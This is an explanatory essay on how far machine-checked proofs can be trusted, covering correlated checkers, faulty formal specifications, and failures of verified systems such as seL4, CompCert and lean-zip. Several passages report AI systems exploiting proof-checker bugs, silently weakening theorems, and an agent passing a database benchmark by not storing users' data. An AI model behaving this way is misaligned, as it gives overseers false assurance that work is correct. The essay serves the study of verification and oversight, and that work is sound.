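The proof about con-leche avoids this by assuming the set theory behind its model is consistent. Nobody can prove that assumption without making another one at least as strong in the relevant sense. Mathematicians believe set theory is consistent because many people have used it for a long time without finding a contradiction, which is much the same reason Pelc trusts the Riemann mapping theorem. They have less experience with the large infinities that Lean's full logic requires.

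Con-ron reduces the need to trust Lean's compiler but increases the need to trust Rust's. Each additional proof can rule out a class of mistakes, but some software, hardware and axioms always have to be trusted. People trust these for ordinary reasons, such as long use and the lack of any known failure.

### Why two checkers are not a million times better than none

Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand. It is tempting to multiply and conclude that both will accept a bad proof only one time in a million. That calculation assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent. If each checker has the same probability p of accepting a bad proof, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, then the probability that both accept it is

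p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0, this is one in a million. With a modest correlation of 0.1, it is about one in ten thousand. If the second program copied the relevant code from the first, as lean4lean did with inductive types, ρ may be close to 1 for faults in that code, in which case the second check adds almost no protection against them.

Programmers who work separately can also make the same mistake, because they read the same documentation and find the same parts of the logic confusing. In the table of faults, nanoda accepted two of the four bogus proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. If half were the true rate, adding nanoda would reduce the chance of a false acceptance only from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, especially as people found these faults by looking for them, but they are enough to rule out treating the checkers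 as independent.

The other problem with the calculation is that "one in a thousand" describes proofs that turn up at random. Someone who wants a false proof accepted will search for one. Even if the checkers' mistakes were completely independent, and each attempt had only a one-in-a-million chance of getting past both, a million different attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

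A searcher who knows about the bugs can do far better than this, because they can design one file that exploits a fault in each checker, as Kumar's did. Protection against a search depends on whether any file can get past both checkers and how much work it takes to find one.

A search like this can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep revising its proof about the pump until both checkers accept it. If the safety property is false, no valid proof exists, and the system can finish only by finding a fault in both checkers. Breitner considers this danger theoretical so far, having never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But OpenAI's models found such bugs when asked, and the company in this example could not easily tell whether its system had found a proof or a bug.

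The company can make a successful search less likely by limiting the number of attempts and by keeping one checker out of the loop to run only on the final proof. That checker should share as little as possible with those the AI system has been working against. If the loop used the official kernel and nanoda, for example, con-leche would be a good choice for the final check because its algorithm, unlike theirs, has a proof. No combination of checkers will help if the proof is correct but the formal statement is not what people meant.

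## Does the checked theorem say what its readers think it says?

No checker can answer Pollack's question "What theorem is it?", so someone has to read the statement and its definitions. The reader looks up each term in the statement, then the terms in those definitions, and so on until they reach definitions they already trust.

Checking that a theorem says what its readers think it says is usually much less work than checking its proof, but it matters just as much. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal proof to oversee AI systems, warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

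How much work the reader saves depends mostly on how many new definitions the statement needs. Xena's post of November 2026 gives two examples of statements that need many. One is a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the concepts involved.

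The other is a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced by the AI company Axiom. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write following plans reviewed by people. A reader needs to check only the definitions that matter, which take up about 5,600 of those lines, but at a minute a line that would still take more than 90 hours. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to none of the classification's infinite families.

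### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

The same post lists four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean lets people define false statements, so the code still compiles, and only an attempted proof would fail.

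The mismatch can also be much larger than a stray zero. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

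Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not answered all four questions for many of the papers, but saw no reason to expect bad answers.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the proposition in the Lean file, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement people advertise. In the Lech example, the first two differ. A pump manufacturer could get the first two right and still mislead customers with a brochure that says "mathematically proved safe" when the theorem covers only the cap function.

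The second question, whether the code compiles, is routine to answer for small projects, but compiling does not show that the proof is complete. In Lean, the placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference warns that the blue double tick appears beside a theorem even if a lemma it depends on contains "sorry".

The third question therefore needs a separate check, using Lean's list of the axioms each theorem depends on. A missing proof appears in that list as an axiom called "sorryAx". If the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, the proof has no such gaps and doesn't rely on any extra assumption added as an axiom.

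Software can also wrongly report that a proof has succeeded. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of problems that developers use to test AI provers. It describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success without the kernel checking the theorem in the normal way. At least three proofs credited to the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug.

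The fourth question is whether the kernel has accepted a false proof. The main remedy is to recheck the proof with the other kernels that de Moura and colleagues now ship with Lean.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies all four questions to 26 Lean files behind the pages of a website written by an AI model. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. Eight theorems depended on an extra standard axiom, though nobody had edited them, because the new version found a different proof of a basic fact about equality. After repairs, six kernel checks accepted all 26 files. But AI agents that compared the web pages with the Lean statements found 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved. They flagged another 20 for later, mostly cases where a file proves something about its own definition but the page describes the real thing the definition represents.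 This is one small site auditing itself, but running more kernels would not have revealed any of the 13 errors.

### "The error is at most 2"

Suppose the infusion pump's designers want the delivered rate to stay within 2 millilitres per hour of the requested rate. Let x be the delivered rate and y the requested rate, both natural numbers. An AI system writes the specification as

x − y ≤ 2

Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero. If the nurse requests 50 and the pump delivers 3, Lean computes 3 − 50 as 0, which is at most 2. The formula holds, although the true gap is 47 and the patient is getting a small fraction of the drug.

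| Delivered, x | Requested, y | True gap | x − y in natural numbers | Formula allows it? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 3 | 47 | 47 | No | No |
| 3 | 50 | 47 | 0 | Yes | No |

The formula is actually equivalent to x ≤ y + 2, so it limits overdoses but not underdoses. Like the first specification for cap, it allows a pump that never delivers anything. If both rates are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the formula allows 5,350 of the 10,201 possible pairs, and in 4,851 of those the rates differ by more than 2.

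Switching to integers would not be enough, because −47 is also at most 2. The specification needs the absolute value, |x − y| ≤ 2, and must convert x and y to integers before subtracting, since natural-number subtraction would already have made the difference 0. It is simpler to avoid subtraction and require both x ≤ y + 2 and y ≤ x + 2. The natural-number version is especially easy to misread because its subtraction never gives a negative answer, so the result looks like the size of the gap.

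Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately used the same trick on the Goldbach conjecture, stated as the claim that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis replaced "the sum equals n" with "the sum minus n equals zero". The primes 3 and 3 then work for every n, because the subtraction stops at zero and 6 − n therefore always gives 0. The proof correctly passed all six kernel checks, since the altered statement is true. Trying n = 20 exposes the problem, because 3 + 3 is not 20. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 and 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

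Lean has other conventions like this. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of −1 in the real numbers. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean proofs, mentions that the lower bound of an empty set of numbers is also 0, with no error message. These defaults make proofs easier to write but are dangerous in a specification. If a specification defines a pump's average error as the total error divided by the number of readings, then "the average error is at most 2" is true even for a sensor that has never taken a reading.

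Programs can find many of these traps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that look for risky operations, try to prove that each is harmless (for example, that y is never greater than x), and report the operation if the proof fails. Running all the checkers on about 10,000 problems produced 4,833 findings. Some of these are false alarms, and several of the problem collections are versions of one another, so the total is not a count of distinct errors. But 398 findings came with a machine-checked demonstration of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

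A checker of this kind would flag x − y in the pump's specification. It would flag nothing if someone switched to integers and forgot the absolute value, because the subtraction would then be ordinary. To catch that mistake, the designers have to compare the formula with the property they want.

Designers can check the specification by testing it on cases whose answers they know. The table above does this with three pairs, and the test works because the specification should reject two of them. Designers who tried only examples of a pump working properly would find that the formula allowed all of them.

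Another way to check a specification is to try to prove something that should follow from it. The gap between two numbers is the same in either order, so if the specification allows x and y, it should also allow y and x. The proof fails because the specification allows 3 and 50 in only one order.

A second person could also write the specification independently and then try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If that person wrote "x ≤ y + 2 and y ≤ x + 2", the proof would fail at the same pair. Proving equivalence takes some effort even when both versions are right. In ProofNet, one of the collections that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, two releases define a "perfect set" differently. A mathematician would switch freely between the definitions, but in Lean someone has to prove that they agree. The method fails if both people make the same mistake, so the second person should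 work from a description of the hazard rather than the first person's formula.

### Assumptions, axioms and notation

A theorem can have the right conclusion and still be worthless because its assumptions can never all be true. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuous*. Suppose the pump's specification assumes in one place that the pressure reading in the tube is at most 80, the top of the sensor's range, and elsewhere defines a blocked tube as one with a reading above 100. The designers then prove that if the reading is in range and the tube is blocked, the pump stops. No reading is both at most 80 and above 100, so the theorem holds even for a pump that cannot stop.

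The remedy is to prove that the assumptions are satisfiable by giving an example that meets all of them. Here the designers would look for a suitable pressure reading and find none. The example should be a state that could occur in normal use, because a theorem whose assumptions hold only when the pump's power is off is almost as useless as a vacuous one.

Contradictory assumptions turn up in practice. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, another of the audited collections, required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. Nothing could satisfy this condition, so a trivial proof was enough. The cause again seems to have been zero, since shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that AI systems could also put inconsistent variables before a theorem, where someone who reads only the theorem would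 miss them. Tricks like this had been rare until then.

Assumptions can also be consistent but unproved. *ProofVMM* describes a result that relied on five unproved assumptions but was attached to a target that did not include them. Similarly, a manufacturer could prove that the pump is safe if the motor reads its instructions correctly, then announce only that the pump is safe.

Leaving out an assumption usually makes a theorem false or harder to prove, but it takes expertise to tell whether it has. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the formal version of a textbook exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is an axiom in Lean. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

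An extra axiom is an assumption that does not appear in the statement. If a file declares "cap(x) never exceeds 100" as an axiom, the proof of the pump's safety limit is one line long. The axiom listing shows that axiom. Rute would allow an axiom that stands for an important earlier result too hard to formalise, but thinks every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. It is important to request the list for the particular theorem, because Artificial Wasteland found that Lean's check of a whole project prints one combined list, which includes the axioms used by Lean's own library.

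The axiom listing leaves out assumptions stated in the theorem itself. If an AI system turns an awkward axiom into an "if" at the start of the theorem, the axiom disappears from the listing, but the result still depends on it. The listing for the vacuous theorem about the blocked tube would also contain no awkward axioms.

Misleading notation is harder to spot by reading. Lean lets people define their own symbols, so a file could make "≤" stand for a relation that holds between any two numbers. The line "cap(x) ≤ 100" would then look right but place no limit on cap(x). The tool comparator protects against this. According to The Lean Language Reference, someone trustworthy first writes a "challenge" file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it uses match the challenge exactly, and that the proof uses only permitted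 axioms. Some external checkers can also print a statement without the file's own notation.

Comparator prevents an AI system from quietly changing the theorem it was asked to prove, but it cannot detect a mistake by the person who wrote the challenge file, such as stating the property as x − y ≤ 2.

### Is a successful proof evidence that the definitions are right?

According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly is that its code proves the statement. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If someone had made a mistake in defining one of the sporadic groups, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false and have no valid proof.

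The argument works only for mistakes that make a theorem false. If a faulty definition added a group that is not simple to the list, every simple group would still be on it, so the proof would still go through. A definition of "simple" that was too strict would also make the theorem easier to prove. The two earlier examples from number theory differ in the same way. Nobody could prove the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero, so failed attempts to prove it would reveal the error, whereas Karazoupis's version of Goldbach was far easier to prove than the real conjecture.

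Suppose that out of 100 formal statements, 90 are faithful, 5 are false because of a mistake, and 5 are far too weak. Suppose also that an AI system proves all the weak ones and none of the false ones.

| Faithful statements it proves | Total it proves | Share of proved statements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 90 | 95 | about 5% |
| 45 of 90 | 50 | 10% |
| 9 of 90 | 14 | about 36% |

Before any proofs, 10 per cent of the statements were wrong. If the system can prove every faithful statement, the share of wrong statements among those it proves is roughly half that. If it can prove only half of the faithful statements, a proof is no evidence that a statement is faithful. If the faithful statements are very hard to prove, a proof should make people more suspicious of the statement.

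The classification is a favourable case, because mathematicians already believed the theorem and had a proof to follow. Proofs of safety properties often lack these advantages. When a proof about a pump fails, the engineers may have found a bug in the pump, which is one of the main benefits of attempting the proof. But they may also add an assumption and try again. If they or an AI system keep doing this until the proof succeeds, the theorem will probably be too weak. An unexpectedly short or easy proof is a good reason to reread the theorem's statement.

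### Why safety specifications are harder to audit

Some safety specifications are easy to read. The limit on the cap function takes one line to state, while the Hodge conjecture takes thousands. Engineers can also test a specification against recordings from real pumps, and most of pure mathematics has no equivalent test. But a safety specification usually lacks several things that help people find mistakes in mathematical statements.

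One reason to trust a definition, as with a theorem, is its record of use. According to Hales, Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors. If one of its central definitions were wrong, somebody would probably find that an expected theorem was false or that a result they needed did not follow. But a manufacturer's definition of "blocked tube" may appear in only one project, where the only theorems about it are those the manufacturer wanted to prove. Mathematicians also find out that a theorem is too weak when they try to build on it, but a hospital does not derive further theorems from a proof about its pumps.

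A formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can be compared with an agreed wording, but there is no point at which a list of hazards is clearly complete. Someone who reads an infusion pump's specification can judge whether each condition is right, but nothing in the text shows that a condition is missing. A specification about flow rates may omit air bubbles in the tube, and a reviewer will notice only by checking it against their own list of dangers. Nobody knows how to state some properties formally, such as a neural network's ability to recognise a pedestrian.

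Checking even a famous mathematical statement can take a while. Gusev and Bernal Neira noted later in September that comparing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes statement with the mathematical claim was part of an unfinished review. Once mathematicians have made that comparison, they need not repeat it unless the statement or its definitions change. But a manufacturer may change its specification with every new model of pump, and someone must then read at least the changed parts and everything that depends on them.

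Finally, the person who can read the specification often does not know what it should require. A Lean expert may see that x − y ≤ 2 allows underdoses and assume this is intentional, because overdoses sound like the real danger. A nurse knows that delivering 3 instead of 50 can be just as serious, but probably cannot read Lean. Both can read a table of delivered and requested rates, so the designers should ask the nurse to fill in the "Should it?" column before anyone writes the formula.

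## How have systems with machine-checked proofs failed in use?

Engineers have used software with machine-checked proofs for more than fifteen years, and others have tried hard to break it. Nearly all the faults they have reported were outside what the proof covered. In 1988 a philosopher argued that every proof about a program must leave something uncovered.

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that no proof could guarantee how a program will perform, even in principle. People can prove things about an algorithm by logic alone because it is an abstract object. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and people learn how physical systems behave from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer thought verification looked possible only because people use the word "program" for both.

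On Fetzer's view, the theorem that cap(x) ≤ 100 for every integer x is certain, but the claim that a particular infusion pump will never exceed 100 is not. He called the first kind of verification absolute and the second relative.

Fetzer's targets included the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this in his 1989 review of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. A mathematician wrote in to point out that Barwise had left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the machine's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer was right if it means the physical surroundings, and Hoare was right if it means the model.

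Ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson, sent the journal a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). It called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he had invented the goal of an absolute guarantee. But *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft by the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1989), described the goal as eliminating the testing of programs on cases. So Fetzer was exaggerating an ambition that some people in the field did have.

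McCarthy accepted that a verified program could still fail, for example because the manual described the machine wrongly. He thought people should write two specifications for any program that acts on the world. For an airport's landing program, one would cover the program's inputs and outputs, such as clearing a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. The other would require that planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors and on pilots following instructions.

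Other critics, whose letter Barwise describes, replied that engineers can model a computer down to its logic gates. A physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they thought that if such a small gap ruined verification, it would ruin physics too. Barwise largely agreed, and treated program verification as ordinary applied mathematics. He worried more about modelling a computer's users and surroundings, and called modelling the computer itself "a piece of cake" by comparison.

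Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list, offers a much shorter refutation. If the specification is a logical truth, which holds whatever happens, then every running program satisfies it and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program against any specification, but it doesn't help with a specification that a program could fail to meet.

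Part of Fetzer's argument still holds. A proof about a running program shows that the program meets its specification if the machine behaves as the model describes, and people need observation to support that assumption. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that this is a problem only for someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. How much the assumption matters in practice is an empirical question.

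### seL4

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Its developers completed the main proof in Isabelle on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. On that day they removed the last "sorry", which marks a missing proof in Isabelle as it does in Lean.

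The theorem is a *refinement* result, as Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, explain. An abstract specification describes the effect of every request that a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel carries it out. The theorem is roughly that the C code never does anything the specification rules out:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

If someone then proves that every step the specification allows keeps two programs' memory separate, the same is true of the C code.

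The proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and is about 200,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The whole project took about 25 person-years. According to a slide by Heiser (2009), testing found 16 bugs and verification found about 460, of which 160 were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification. The comparison favors verification, which took 12 person-years against two months of testing and debugging, but 160 bugs is still roughly one for every 50 lines of C.

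The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorem to apply to a real machine. The main items are these:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | The main proof covers only C |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code work | The proof begins once the kernel is loaded |
| The hardware behaves as the model describes | Tampering or a cosmic ray could change the memory |
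| Managing the processor's caches does not affect what the kernel does | The model leaves out these stores of recently used data |
| No other device overwrites the kernel's memory | Some devices can write to memory directly |
| The model includes every way that secrets could leak | The confidentiality proof covers only the leaks in the model |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because a program can sometimes learn a secret from how long an operation takes. They also assume that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but advise anyone worried about this to look at the other assumptions first. In slides for the 2009 paper, Klein and colleagues advertised "0 bugs" with an asterisk and the note "conditions apply".

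The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. It does report small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware.

In July 2026 one of the assumptions about caches failed. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough permissions could keep a permission for a piece of memory after that memory became inaccessible. If the program then requested cache maintenance on that memory from seL4, the whole system crashed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the fault as critical and says it affected every earlier version, including verified ones. Two of the standard toolkits for building seL4 systems do not give programs the permissions needed to cause the crash.

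In 2009 Klein and colleagues had written that their theorem implied "the kernel will never crash". The theorem was still valid after the crash, but this summary of it was wrong for those machines. The seL4 Foundation attributes the fault to an assumption, which is debatable because the kernel itself had failed to check whether the memory was still accessible. The proof did not require that check, because the model treated cache maintenance as harmless. The claim of "no defects in verified code" is therefore partly true by definition. If a defect means a departure from the specification, a valid proof rules it out, and any other fault is attributed to something other than the verified code.

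The same release fixed another fault in verified versions, which let one program's data in a processor register leak to another program or be overwritten. It also fixed a much worse fault in an unverified version, which let an attacker run their own code with complete control of the machine. The developers then audited the code that the proofs do not cover, and thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems they fixed in version 17.0.0. The proofs also apply only to single-core configurations (Heiser, 2026), so a customer who chooses seL4 for its proof but runs it across several cores is using an unverified version.

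### Random tests of C compilers

If a compiler translates source code wrongly, a proof about that code may not hold for the compiled program. On some processors, seL4's developers use automatic tools to check that the compiled program matches the C code. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof in Rocq that its translation is correct. The original proof was 42,000 lines long and took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026).

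Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct output, so if its compiled versions print different outputs, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced a wrong program without warning.

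CompCert's wrong programs came from its unproved front end, the part that reads the source code. Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. For one program, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's signed 16-bit field can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit because the developers expected the next program in the chain to reject out-of-range numbers. It did reject this one, so the mistake did not produce a wrong program.

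The middle part of a compiler rewrites programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in this part of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's, which had a proof. In a passage that the seL4 Foundation quotes, they report that by early 2011 they had spent about six CPU-years looking for an error that made the then-current development version of CompCert produce a wrong program, without finding one.

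This is the best evidence that proofs prevent bugs, because the same test ran on verified and unverified programs that do the same job. The comparison is imperfect because CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than the leading compilers and so has fewer chances to get one wrong.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network and have to stay consistent even if some of them fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar). They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results.

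Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the *shim*, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. None were in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate. The protocols are the hardest part to get right and the main subject of the proofs.

The faults in the shim were often ordinary. In one system, each server kept a log on disk so it could recover after a crash. If a server crashed partway through writing an entry, it crashed again when it tried to read the log. The proof assumed that a saved log would be complete.

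Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is encouraging for anyone testing a verified system, because the boundary is usually much smaller than the system.

### A compression program proved correct in Lean

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. Lean (2026) summarised the result by saying that an AI had "proved the code correct". One of the main theorems, in its April version, is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

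decompress(compress(data)) = data

This specification is weak on its own. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, while an attacker would send a file made some other way. The project has other theorems about the compression format.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break lean-zip that April. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, in case Anthropic's Claude gave up on finding out that the code was verified, and asked Claude to look for faults. Claude ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found two faults.

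A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either fault, because its header could give an enormous size for the data inside. No theorems covered lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads the header. The parser used the stated size without checking it against the size of the file, tried to allocate several exabytes of memory, and crashed.

The other fault was the memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but it does the addition in 64 bits. If the header claims the largest possible size, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round:

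(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime reserves 23 bytes, then lets the program read far more data into them and overwrite adjacent memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this fault, the same kind of mistake as the overflow in Bentley's binary search.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but this is weak evidence for the value of the theorems. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system, which prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. In addition, the tools were looking for crashes and memory errors, while the main theorem is about getting the right data back.

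In the same month, zoep wrote that if an AI system's program has a proof and a verified compiler, users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Lean-zip did not have a verified compiler, so it is not a direct counterexample. But the seL4 crash and the faults in the shims show that users must also trust the hardware and any unverified code that the program depends on.

### Where the faults lay

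*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps that let a bad program pass its checks. The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirements and what people actually want. The *model gap* is the difference between the developers' model of the environment and the real world. The *evaluation gap* arises when a program can pass its tests but still break a written requirement in a situation the model allows. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap if its trusted base works, but leaves the other two open.

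Krentsel and colleagues illustrate the first two gaps with an AI agent that was supposed to speed up a database. The agent made it about six times faster by not storing the values that users supplied. The test's values were predictable, so the database could regenerate them on request. This was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users give it. It was also a model gap, because real users' values are not predictable. Fixing one gap would not fix the other.

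The faults in the verified systems can be sorted in a similar way:

| System | Inside the proved part | Specification | Environment model | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, security faults in verified versions fixed in July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CompCert, errors that Csmith found | 0 | 0 | All | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The environment here includes any unverified code that the proved part relies on, such as the shims and CompCert's front end. The sorting involves some judgement. The fault in lean-zip's parser counts as a missing specification because nobody had stated what the parser should do with a false header, but it could also go under the environment. Someone who blames seL4's own code for the missing check would put the crash in the first column.

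The requirement gap may be larger than the table suggests, because testers notice a crash more easily than an error in the specification. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a long-standing gap between what developers expect from seL4's system calls and what its formal specification provides. That gap can cause trouble even when no one has made a programming mistake.

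People can close both gaps for a small, closed problem. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and should output (x + y) mod 256. The circuit has only 65,536 possible input pairs, and the requirement is exact. But the requirement covers only the arithmetic, not the circuit's speed or how hot it gets. They argue that nobody can certify that the model is complete for a system in an open, changing world, because any fuller description of the world is another model. Their point also applies to neural networks, where a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

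### How far the record can be trusted

The record supports testing a verified system hardest at the limits of what its proof covers. For the infusion pump, that means the code that passes the rate to the motor and the way the two store numbers. The designers can spend much less time testing whether cap ever returns 101.

The record is much too small to show how rarely a proved part fails. Suppose that each fault in a verified distributed system has a probability p of being inside the proved part, independently of the others. The chance that none of 16 faults is inside it is then

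(1 − p)¹⁶

If about one fault in six were inside the proved part, a random sample of 16 faults would still have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. Finding none there would therefore be compatible with that share even if the 16 were a random sample. They were not, because they came from three research systems and from testers who chose where to look.

The counts also leave out how much harm each fault could do. Researchers and developers found most of these faults by looking for them, and none of the reports describes an accident. There is also no count of all the verified systems in use, so nobody can work out a failure rate. The systems in the record are mostly small and built by specialist teams, who might have written unusually reliable software without a proof.

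The record may be a poor guide to proofs written by AI systems. People spent years proving seL4 correct and found about 150 mistakes in the specification along the way. An AI system can finish a proof in days, and zoep warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Language models have also found ways to get false proofs past Lean's kernel. If AI systems write most future proofs and nobody reads the theorems carefully, a larger share of the faults could lie in specifications and tools. Lean-zip, the only system in the table with AI-written proofs, had two faults, one in its specification and one in its tools.

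## How are properties of neural networks proved, and who checks the proofs?

A neural network, like the pump's cap function, is a function from numbers to numbers. A programmer can explain every part of the cap function, but a training process chooses the network's numerical *weights*, and there may be millions of them, none with an explanation. People who want to prove something about a network mostly ignore what the weights mean and calculate which outputs the network can produce.

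Stating the problem takes a network N, a region R of inputs, and a set S of acceptable outputs. The goal is to show that

for every x in R, N(x) is in S

If a network controlled the pump, R might contain every combination of sensor readings that can occur in normal use, and S every rate up to 100 millilitres per hour.

Researchers most often study *local robustness*, the property that small changes to a given input do not change the network's classification. For an input v and a limit ε on the size of the change, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, define it like this:

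for every input u, if ‖v − u‖ ≤ ε, then ArgMax(N(v)) = ArgMax(N(u))

Here ‖v − u‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and ArgMax picks the class with the highest score. If v is a photograph, R is a ball of slightly altered photographs around it. Many other researchers let every pixel change by up to ε at once, which makes R a box.

A *neural-network verifier* is a program that tries to prove such a property. It usually searches for a counterexample, which is an input in R whose output is outside S. The property is false if the verifier finds one and true if it shows that none exists.

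### Bounds and case splits

Most of this work concerns networks made of rectified linear units, or *ReLUs*. A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a sum z, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The cap function min(x, 100) is a tiny ReLU network, because it equals x − ReLU(x − 100).

A network with two units is enough to show how a verifier works:

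y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1

Suppose we want to prove that y ≥ 0. The simplest method is *bound propagation*, which tracks only the range of each quantity, like the verifier that could not confirm that cap(x) − cap(x) is always 0. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the first unit's output. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives

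−1 ≤ y ≤ 2

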